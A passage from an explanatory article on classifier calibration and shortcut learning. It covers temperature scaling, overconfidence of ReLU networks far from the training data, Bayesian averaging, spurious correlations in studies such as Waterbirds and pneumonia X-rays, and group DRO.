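where $T$ is the temperature. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence. As $T$ grows without limit, every class approaches probability $1/K$, and as $T$ approaches zero, the top class approaches probability 1. For the husky, with logits of 5.0, 1.5 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "wolf" from 0.96 to 0.80. The order of the logits never changes, so the classifier returns the same labels as before and its accuracy stays the same.

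To choose $T$, researchers freeze the network and minimize the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples that it did not train on. This can work even though training with the same loss failed, because adjusting a single number allows almost no overfitting. The search takes a fraction of a second. According to Mattei and Loureiro, at the best temperature the network's average loss equals what it would be on average if the predicted probabilities were correct.

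Despite its simplicity, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and a 152-layer ResNet's on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. Guo and colleagues also tried giving each class its own multiplier. The fitted multipliers were nearly all the same, which is good evidence that, on data from the same source as the training data, most of the calibration error came from the overall size of the logits.

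The method depends heavily on the held-out examples. If these contain no dogs on snow either, the wolf classifier may get them all right. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best temperature is zero in that case. Even $T = 0.5$ would raise the husky's probability of being a wolf from 0.96 to 0.999. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, which would keep the probability at 0.96. Tuning $T$ on those photographs could not reveal that the snow is a bad cue.

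### Are newer vision models still overconfident?

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families and found that newer or more accurate models were not generally worse calibrated. MLP-Mixers, which consist entirely of multilayer perceptrons, and Vision Transformers were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. They were still among the best calibrated after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs, as Guo and colleagues had reported, but better calibrated on heavily corrupted images.

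More pretraining data did not explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a family of models that use the ResNet design, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For one BiT model, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They suspected architecture mattered more, but did not isolate the feature responsible.

Small differences in ECE can mislead, because when a bin has few examples, chance alone opens a gap between accuracy and confidence, which inflates the estimate. This bias is smaller for more accurate models. Minderer and colleagues found that ECE could appear to rise or fall with classification error depending on the number of bins, so they also checked measures that need no bins, and the comparison between model families still held.

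In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three designs they considered current, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet rather than overconfident. They compared these with a ResNet and two older transformers. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, so its average confidence was about 77% if it was underconfident in every bin. The older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

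Hekler and colleagues did not determine the cause, but they list architecture, pretraining, data augmentation and regularization as candidates. Label smoothing is one regularizer that could make a network underconfident. It replaces the training target of 1 for the correct label with a lower value, such as 0.9. With two classes, the loss is then lowest when the correct label's logit is 2.2 above the other, which gives a probability of 0.9 however easy the photograph is. A network that is right 98% of the time would still output about 0.9.

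Distribution shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six models. This made the older models more overconfident, and their ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs gathered by the original procedure. The newer models' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 because the shift cancelled part of their underconfidence. Temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs removes that underconfidence but not the rise in confidence caused by the shift. On the two most severe levels of synthetic corruption, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction.

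The pattern also did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned several of the models on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. When they corrupted the skin photographs, calibration error rose along with classification error in every architecture, including the two newer ones. They concluded that the robustness seen on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on vast amounts of similar data, rather than from architecture. This is in tension with Minderer and colleagues' emphasis on architecture, although neither study varied all the possible causes separately.

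Training with plain cross-entropy therefore often makes networks overconfident on familiar images, but a different training recipe can remove that overconfidence or even make them underconfident. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-50 was still overconfident in 2026 because they trained it with plain cross-entropy. None of these recipes changes what happens when several rules fit the training data but only some of them work on other data.

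### One function out of many

A trained network is a single function with fixed weights, $\hat\theta$. For an input $x$, it returns $p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)$, the probability of each label assuming that this function is the right one. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that assumption. Measuring it requires comparing the network's prediction with those of other functions that fit the data about as well.

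Bayesian statistics has a formula for doing so. Let $D$ be the training data, and let $p(\theta \mid D)$ be the plausibility of the weights $\theta$ in the light of those data, called the posterior. The prediction is then an average over all possible weights:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Ordinary training leaves this average out and keeps one setting of the weights.

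A rule based on the ground and a rule based on the animal fit the wolf classifier's training photographs equally well. Suppose that for the husky on snow, the ground rule gives "wolf" a probability of 0.96 and the animal rule gives it 0.03. If both rules are equally plausible, the average is about 0.5. But a trained network contains one of the rules, or some mixture, and outputs only that function's probability. If it outputs 0.96, no one can tell from that number alone that another rule fit the same photographs equally well and would have given 0.03.

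For a wolf on snow, both rules give a high probability, so the average is high. For a photograph so blurred that both rules give 0.5, the average is also 0.5. The average alone can't distinguish the blurred photograph from the husky, but the individual predictions can, because they agree on the blurred photograph, where the uncertainty is aleatoric, and disagree on the husky, where it is epistemic.

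Averaging the probabilities from several functions can lower confidence even if they all predict the same label. Suppose two functions fit equally well, but the top label's logit leads by 9 in one and by 1 in the other. Their probabilities for that label are 0.9999 and 0.73, which average to 0.87. A single function with the average lead of 5 would give 0.993. The curve that converts leads into probabilities flattens at the top, so the smaller lead lowers the average more than the larger lead raises it.

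There are many functions to average over, because a network large enough to fit random labels can fit the real ones in many ways. The fitted functions mostly agree on familiar images, because a real pattern constrains them there, but they can differ on combinations of features that are missing from the training set.

The Bayesian average is not a complete answer to the husky, however. By Bayes' rule,

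$$\frac{p(\theta_1 \mid D)}{p(\theta_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid \theta_1)}{p(D \mid \theta_2)} \cdot \frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)}$$

If the ground rule and the animal rule fit the training data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the photographs don't change the rules' relative plausibility. Someone who initially considers the ground rule nine times as plausible gets an average of 0.87 for "wolf", which is still a confident mistake. The formula helps to the extent that the starting assumptions give substantial weight to the rule that also works outside the training data.

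Clarté and colleagues note that the best possible average requires knowing how the data arose, which nobody does in practice, and that sampling a posterior over so many weights takes a lot of computation. In their simplified network, a version that took less computation and used estimated settings was well calibrated, though it made more errors than the best single fit. Ensembles and Bayesian approximations are attempts to do something similar with real networks.

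### Confidence far from the training data

The geometry of many networks causes a further problem. A network of ReLUs, the units that turn negative numbers into zero, divides the space of all inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within a region the same units are active, so each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

The matrix $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each class, and both $V$ and $a$ differ from region to region.

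In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used this to prove that if $V$ has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a multiple $\alpha x$ on which the network gives some class a probability of at least $1 - \epsilon$. As $\alpha$ grows, that probability tends to 1.

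The proof follows a straight line outwards. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a larger and larger $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a line that has left a region can't enter it again, and since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one for good. From there on, the lead of class $k$ over class $l$ is

$$\alpha \langle v_k - v_l,\, x \rangle + a_k - a_l$$

The difference between the logit of the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ and any other logit grows at a constant rate, so the softmax probability of that class tends to 1. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest value. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on $V$ very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

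In the simplest case, there are two classes and the lead equals the distance $a$ from the starting point. Confidence is then 0.73 at $a = 1$, 0.993 at $a = 5$ and 0.99995 at $a = 10$. These values match the table of scales because distance multiplies the logits as $s$ did there. The small network that fitted labels of 1, 0 and 1 at positions 1, 2 and 3 also becomes more confident with distance. Its output rises by 6 with every step beyond its last threshold. If we read that output as a logit gap, the network's confidence is 0.999 at position 4 and 0.999998 at position 5, although it has no data at either position.

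Training adjusts the slopes in the outer regions, if at all, to fit examples near the centre, so the class predicted far from the centre may have nothing to do with what the input shows. Temperature scaling doesn't help, since a fixed $T$ only slows the growth of confidence with distance. With $T = 2$, the network in the two-class example reaches the same confidence at twice the distance.

Other classifiers lack this property. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares the input with stored training points $x_l$, and each point's influence fades with distance:

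$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from all the stored points, every logit is close to zero, and softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability near $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

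where $A$ is the largest total difference between the coefficients of any two classes. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a distance of about 2.2 is enough to put all ten probabilities between 0.09 and 0.11. High confidence far from the data is thus a property of particular networks and not of softmax, which the RBF network uses as well.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. To test what happens within those limits, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. They then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

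Less artificial inputs gave less extreme results. The same network had an average confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.825 on smoothed noise and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. Neither the noise nor the house numbers belong to any of its ten classes. When the researchers searched near a noise image for the pattern that maximized confidence, the average reached 1.000, and these patterns looked nothing like CIFAR-10 images. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already reported such "fooling images", which people can't recognize but networks label with high confidence. These images show in practice the kind of overconfidence the theorem describes, but they don't follow directly from it because their pixel values are within the permitted range.

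Training can suppress much of this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set, along with versions altered to provoke high confidence, and penalized any confidence on them. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its test error did not increase. Its confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.263. But on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show kinds of objects it was not trained to recognize, its confidence stayed at 0.764. The theorem also still held, so multiplying a noise image by a large enough factor brought confidence back to 99.9%.

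A later fix changes the architecture. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others. An ordinary extra class would not be enough, because its logit would also grow in proportion to distance and might lose the race. They therefore compute its logit from the squares of the network's internal features $G(x)$:

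$$z_{K+1}(x) = \langle w, G(x)^2 \rangle + b, \quad \text{with every entry of } w \text{ positive}$$

Squares eventually outgrow any weighted sum of the features themselves. If the leading original class has a logit of $a$ and the extra class has $0.1a^2$, the original class is more probable at $a = 5$, the two tie at $a = 10$, and at $a = 20$ the original class has a probability of about two in a billion. Rashid and colleagues prove that, under a condition like Hein and colleagues', a ReLU network assigns almost every input to the extra class once the input is scaled up far enough. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs closer to the training data, and for those the extra class has to be trained on a collection of outside images.

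They also point out that some networks already avoid this problem. Layer normalization rescales a layer's activity separately for each input, which keeps the logits bounded however extreme the input is. Batch normalization doesn't keep them bounded, because it relies on the scale of the training data. Bounded logits prevent confidence from tending to 1, but it can still be very high. With two classes, for example, a logit that is 10 larger than the other gives a confidence of 0.99995.

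### Does softmax estimate uncertainty at all?

A deep network's softmax output can serve as an uncertainty estimate, although deep networks are often said to have no inherent one. Hein and colleagues, who proved a damaging result about softmax confidence, note that softmax is the correct function for turning the logits of a network trained with cross-entropy into an estimate of $P(Y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. On data from the same source as the training data, that estimate can be quite good. LeNet's was reasonable without any correction, and ConvNeXt's ECE of 0.016 after temperature scaling means that its confidence and accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on average. Its output therefore gives a usable estimate of how often photographs from that source turn out to have another label, whether because the labels are noisy or because the network's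 features can't separate the classes.

A network's output probability is conditional on the one function that training returned. It doesn't account for the possibility that a different function is right. An ordinary classifier therefore has no inherent estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, which includes uncertainty about which function is right.

Confidence tends to drop somewhat on unfamiliar inputs, so it is a partial warning sign. Hein and colleagues measured how well it separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones using AUROC, which here is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing would score 0.5. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 0.85 with house numbers as the unfamiliar images and 0.86 with CIFAR-100 photographs. It scored only 0.035 with noise that the researchers had optimized for high confidence, which means it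 was nearly always more confident about the noise than about real photographs.

The husky on snow is far from the outer regions of input space that Hein and colleagues' theorem covers, and both its fur and the snow resemble what the network was trained on. The drop in confidence that helps identify a house number as unfamiliar may therefore not occur. If a classifier uses only the ground, it produces the same logits for a husky and a wolf on the same snow, and adjusting its confidence cannot distinguish them.

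## How do correlations in a dataset make a classifier confidently wrong?

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of wolves and dogs. In 95% of the photographs, wolves appear against snow and dogs against grass. In the other 5%, the backgrounds are swapped. A classifier that uses only the background minimizes its cross-entropy loss by giving a probability of 0.95 to the label that usually goes with the background, which is how often that label is correct. On new photographs from the same source, it is right 95% of the time at a confidence of 0.95, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

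If people then use the classifier where backgrounds match less often, its confidence stays at 0.95 while its accuracy falls to the new matching rate.

| Background matches the animal | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.52 |
| 5% of the time | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.85 |

Giving both labels a probability of 0.5 on every photograph would produce a log loss of only 0.69, so once the match rate drops to 50%, the classifier's probabilities are worse than uninformative ones. Calibration on familiar data doesn't prevent this, because the probability of 0.95 only reflects how often the background matched the label in training. Temperature scaling on familiar photographs would choose a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. When the background matches 5%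 of the time, no temperature could lower the classifier's confidence to its accuracy, since the larger of two probabilities can't go below 0.5.

The classifier also makes errors on the original photographs that don't show up in the perfect ECE. It gets 95 out of 100 right, with a confidence of 0.95 on every prediction. That confidence is 0.05 too low for each correct prediction and 0.95 too high for each of the 5 wrong ones. Both differences total 4.75, and they cancel in ECE because all 100 predictions have the same confidence and so fall into the same bin.

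A large network could do even worse by memorizing the exceptions in the training set, which could push its confidence close to 1. If it still relied on the background in new photographs, the three gaps would be about 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95.

### Snow, hospitals and camera traps

The wolf and husky classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, that used features from an early layer of a pretrained Inception network. The researchers trained it on only 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

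The researchers tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. They showed ten predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the researchers highlighted the parts of each photograph that had most influenced the prediction, three students trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment measured the students' trust, not the classifier's confidence. It is also poor evidence that networks learn shortcuts in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the photographs to produce one.

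In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a shortcut that no one had deliberately added to the data. They trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested it on new X-rays from both and on X-rays from a third hospital system in Indiana. The network's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without, was 0.931 on the new X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

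The network's AUROC of 0.931 on the combined data was inflated by the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A score based only on the hospital has two values, so its AUROC is the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ranking the test X-rays by hospital alone, which gave 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that ranking can't separate pneumonia cases from the rest, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. A separate network could identify the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either place.

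To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, they assembled five groups of 20,000 patients. Half of each group came from each hospital, and the overall pneumonia rate was always 5%. Only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
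| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on. The networks trained on the four unbalanced groups all did significantly worse in Indiana, but the one trained on the balanced group did not. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are imprecise (the 95% interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but the pattern is good evidence that the networks used a shortcut.

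It is less clear what in the image served as the cue. Zech and colleagues found that the metal tokens technicians place on patients to mark left and right strongly influenced the separate network that identified hospitals. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) states that pneumonia networks rely on the tokens instead of learning the signs of disease, which Zech and colleagues did not show. The scores within each hospital suggest that the pneumonia network had learned some signs of disease, though perhaps less than 0.805 implies, because it may also have used the department as a cue. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and a network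 could tell the two departments apart perfectly.

Zech and colleagues measured calibration and found it very poor across hospitals. The slope of a calibration plot should be 1, but it was 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and 10.4 for the reverse. If these are slopes of observed frequency against predicted probability, a rise of ten percentage points in the Mount Sinai network's predictions went with a rise of about half a point in actual pneumonia. However, each of these networks was trained at only one hospital, so it could not have learned to use differences between hospitals as a cue. A simpler explanation is that a network trained where a third of X-rays show pneumonia will overpredict it at a hospital where one in a hundred do. Zech and colleagues therefore found a shortcut and severe miscalibration, but did not establish that the shortcut caused the miscalibration.

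A third case comes from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat. Each location has a constant background and its own mix of species, so the background helps predict the animal. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained an Inception network on camera-trap photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest. Its error was 19.06% on other days at the same locations and 41.04% at nine new locations in the same region.

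Cropping each photograph to the animal removed most of the background and roughly halved the error rates, to 8.14% at the old locations and 19.56% at the new ones. The rate at new locations was still more than twice as high, so the background was probably not the only problem. Differences in lighting, camera type and viewing angle may account for some of the remaining gap. The mix of species is an unlikely cause, because it was similar across the old locations and the new ones as a whole. *WildIng* (2026) still uses this collection to test how well wildlife models transfer between regions.

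Beery and colleagues reported confidence only for individual examples. At one new location, the network labelled a bobcat "cat" in three successive images with an average confidence of 0.82. In their opening picture, a commercial service labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" at 0.99, but for a cow on a beach its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all at 0.97 or higher. This is weaker evidence of confident error, because those labels fit the scene and the mistake was leaving out the cow. The results for short bursts of images are more informative. In about 6% of bursts at new locations, compared with about 3% at familiar ones, the network labelled at least one image correctly but its most confident label was wrong.

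### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Researchers can measure a correlation's effect much more exactly when they build it into the dataset themselves. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, as in the worked example. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land. According to *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), 184 show landbirds on water.

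Bird and background together define four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group $g$ has the lowest:

$$\min_{g} \ \mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid G = g)$$

A classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate on average and 0% accurate in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. They weighted the average by the training proportions because each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in their test set. The network therefore used the bird to some extent, but in the worst group it was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. It had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land.

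The gap was larger on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. A network trained to tell blond from dark hair had an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Blond men, the smallest group, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

Sagawa and colleagues measured only accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) also measured confidence, on Waterbirds, CelebA and three other datasets. The models gave a disproportionate number of confident wrong answers on the groups where they were least accurate. Among these studies, this is the most direct evidence that shortcuts and confident errors occur together.

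Jones and colleagues then let the classifiers abstain when their confidence was below a threshold. Average accuracy improved on every dataset as the threshold rose. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group fell, so the classifier's more confident answers in that group were more likely to be wrong. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. Another dataset contains chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a network can use the tube as a cue and miss patients without one, including some who have not yet been diagnosed or treated.

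A theorem by Jones and colleagues helps explain why keeping only answers above a confidence threshold can lower accuracy. Define an answer's margin as its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong, with confidence measured as half the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the margins in a group follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. Accuracy is then 31% with no threshold, but 18% among answers with a probability of at least 0.982 (a margin of at least 2 in either direction) and 13% among those with at least 0.998. With a mean of +1, the same thresholds raise accuracy from 69% to 82% and 87%. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric curves of this general kind, whether a threshold raises or lowers accuracy depends on whether accuracy starts above or below 50%. The 41.1% accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues found on CelebA fits this result, but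 the mixed results on Waterbirds show that real margins do not always follow such curves.

### Why training prefers the cue

The cross-entropy loss itself explains part of the preference. Return to the wolves and dogs, and suppose the correct label's lead over the other is

$$m = a\,c + b$$

where $c$ is 1 if the background matches and −1 if it doesn't, $a$ is the weight on the background, and $b$ is the weight on the animal's shape, which always matches. If $p$ is the probability of the correct label, a photograph pushes $b$ upwards with a force of $1 - p$. At the start of training every $p$ is 0.5, so 100 photographs push with a total force of 50. Once the network has learned the background, $p$ is 0.95 on 95 photographs and 0.05 on the other 5, and the total is

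$$95 \times 0.05 + 5 \times 0.95 = 9.5$$

The training signal for learning the animal's shape has dropped by about four-fifths before the network has learned anything about that shape. If the background had always matched and confidence had reached 0.99, the total would be 1.

This simple model would still learn the shape eventually, but a deep network first has to build a detector for the shape. That is slow, and the network can memorize the five exceptions in the meantime. Memorizing them removes half of the remaining force. The exceptions were also the only examples that kept the weight on the background from growing, so once they are memorized, confidence on the other 95 photographs rises and their force shrinks too.

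*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with points in a plane and a two-layer network of 500 hidden units. In one arrangement, the network needed both coordinates to separate the classes and learned a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and a different optimizer did not change this.

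The cue also has to be easy to learn, or the network would not learn it first. Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, or instead of them, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data with several features, each of which was enough to predict the label. In one dataset, a single straight boundary could separate the classes using one feature, while the other features needed a boundary with several pieces. Scrambling the simple feature after training reduced AUROC to 0.5, the level of guessing, but scrambling all the complex ones left it at 1.0, so the networks had not used them.

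It is unclear how far this applies to photographs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic data because there is no general definition of a feature. The paper's proof covers only networks with one hidden layer.

Results on Waterbirds suggest a milder form of simplicity bias. After one pass over the training data, Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, very close to those of a classifier that uses only the background. After 300 passes, worst-group accuracy had risen to 60.0%. So the network learned the background first, as simplicity bias predicts, but later learned to use other features too.

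Such networks may learn the bird's features quite well but make little use of them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared networks trained on ordinary Waterbirds images with networks trained on the birds alone. Both recognized birds without backgrounds about equally well. *HSFM* (2026) likewise attributes the errors mainly to the decision rule applied to the features, rather than to missing features. Pretraining probably helps, since Sagawa and colleagues' network, for example, did not have to learn to recognize objects from 4,795 images alone.

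Recent work supports the idea that networks memorize the exceptions. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed perturbation to the training images of a fully trained network. Predictions flipped far more often on images that went against the spurious correlation, as expected if the network had fitted those images individually. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks often reached perfect accuracy on minority groups in training but did poorly on the same groups in testing. They relied almost exclusively on the spurious cue when it was very simple, such as background brightness.

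Preventing memorization is not enough to fix this. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that standard training gave poor worst-group accuracy both in networks large enough to fit every training example and in smaller networks that could not. When Sagawa and colleagues used a very strong weight penalty, the network could no longer memorize the training images of waterbirds on land and misclassified most of them. Worst-group accuracy on test images fell to 21.3%.

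### Shortcuts in text

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the sentences in datasets for this task, and their contradictions contain unusually many negation words such as "no", "never" and "nothing". A classifier that treats "no" as a sign of contradiction would misclassify "The hotel was full" and "The hotel had no free rooms", where the first sentence implies the second. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on MultiNLI, a large dataset of this kind. They grouped the examples by correct label and by whether they contained negation words. BERT's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

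Jones and colleagues also measured confidence on this task. When the classifier answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. Confidence therefore helped identify correct answers in both groups, but much less so where the shortcut failed.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied another cue in this task, word overlap. "The nurse thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the nurse" contain the same words, so a classifier that treats overlap as implication would wrongly predict that the first sentence implies the second.

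An older example shows how a standard test can favour the worse classifier. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes a support vector machine (not a deep network) that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism partly by message headers and author names. It scored 94.0% on its own test set and 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. After the researchers removed many of the misleading features and retrained the model, it scored 88.6% on the test set and 69.0% on the web pages.

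### Training methods against shortcuts

If researchers know which group each training example belongs to, they can sample all groups equally often. In the wolf example, the background would then match the animal half the time, and a classifier that used only the background could do no better than predict a probability of 0.5.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, goes further and minimizes the loss of the worst group:

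$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \ \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss on an example, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ averages over the training examples in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, increases the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group. Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method before comparing them, so their figures for standard training differ slightly from those above.

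| Training method | Waterbirds: average / worst group | CelebA: average / worst group | MultiNLI: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% / 63.7% | 94.9% / 47.8% | 82.8% / 66.4% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1% / 88.0% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 81.2% / 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

The gains on images are large, and average accuracy falls by only a few points. Equal sampling failed on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group. Group DRO, which minimizes the largest group loss, also needs strong regularization or early stopping. With standard settings on CelebA, it had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training, 41.1%. Once a network has memorized every training example, it has almost no loss in any group, so minimizing the largest one has little effect.

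Group DRO may make a classifier's confidence more reliable as well as improve its accuracy. When Jones and colleagues had networks trained this way abstain below a confidence threshold, accuracy on the remaining predictions improved in every group.

The main limit is that somebody has to identify the spurious feature in advance and label it throughout the training set, though the labels don't need to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training under the same strong weight penalty. The Waterbirds results may also be optimistic, because researchers tune their methods on a validation set that is balanced between backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would be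 harder with a validation set drawn from ordinary training data.

Kumar's method does not use group labels. It treats images whose predictions flip under perturbation as exceptions to the correlation and gives them more influence in a new round of training. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for training with the true group labels.

Retraining only the last layer takes less computation. This method keeps the network's features fixed and fits a new final layer on data where the background doesn't predict the bird. In the simple model above, this means choosing $a$ and $b$ again. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports large improvements in worst-group performance on Waterbirds. The method needs some data without the correlation, and it can't add features that the network never learned. In the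 same paper, a network trained with no minority examples had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% before any retraining.

More data helps only if it breaks the correlation. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped images from their ten locations, accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Going from two locations to ten also made little difference, though they expect that far more than ten would narrow the gap. In the pneumonia study, AUROC in Indiana was 0.641 when nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 0.732 when each hospital supplied half, with the same number of patients and the same overall pneumonia rate.

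### Do large pretrained models still fail this way?

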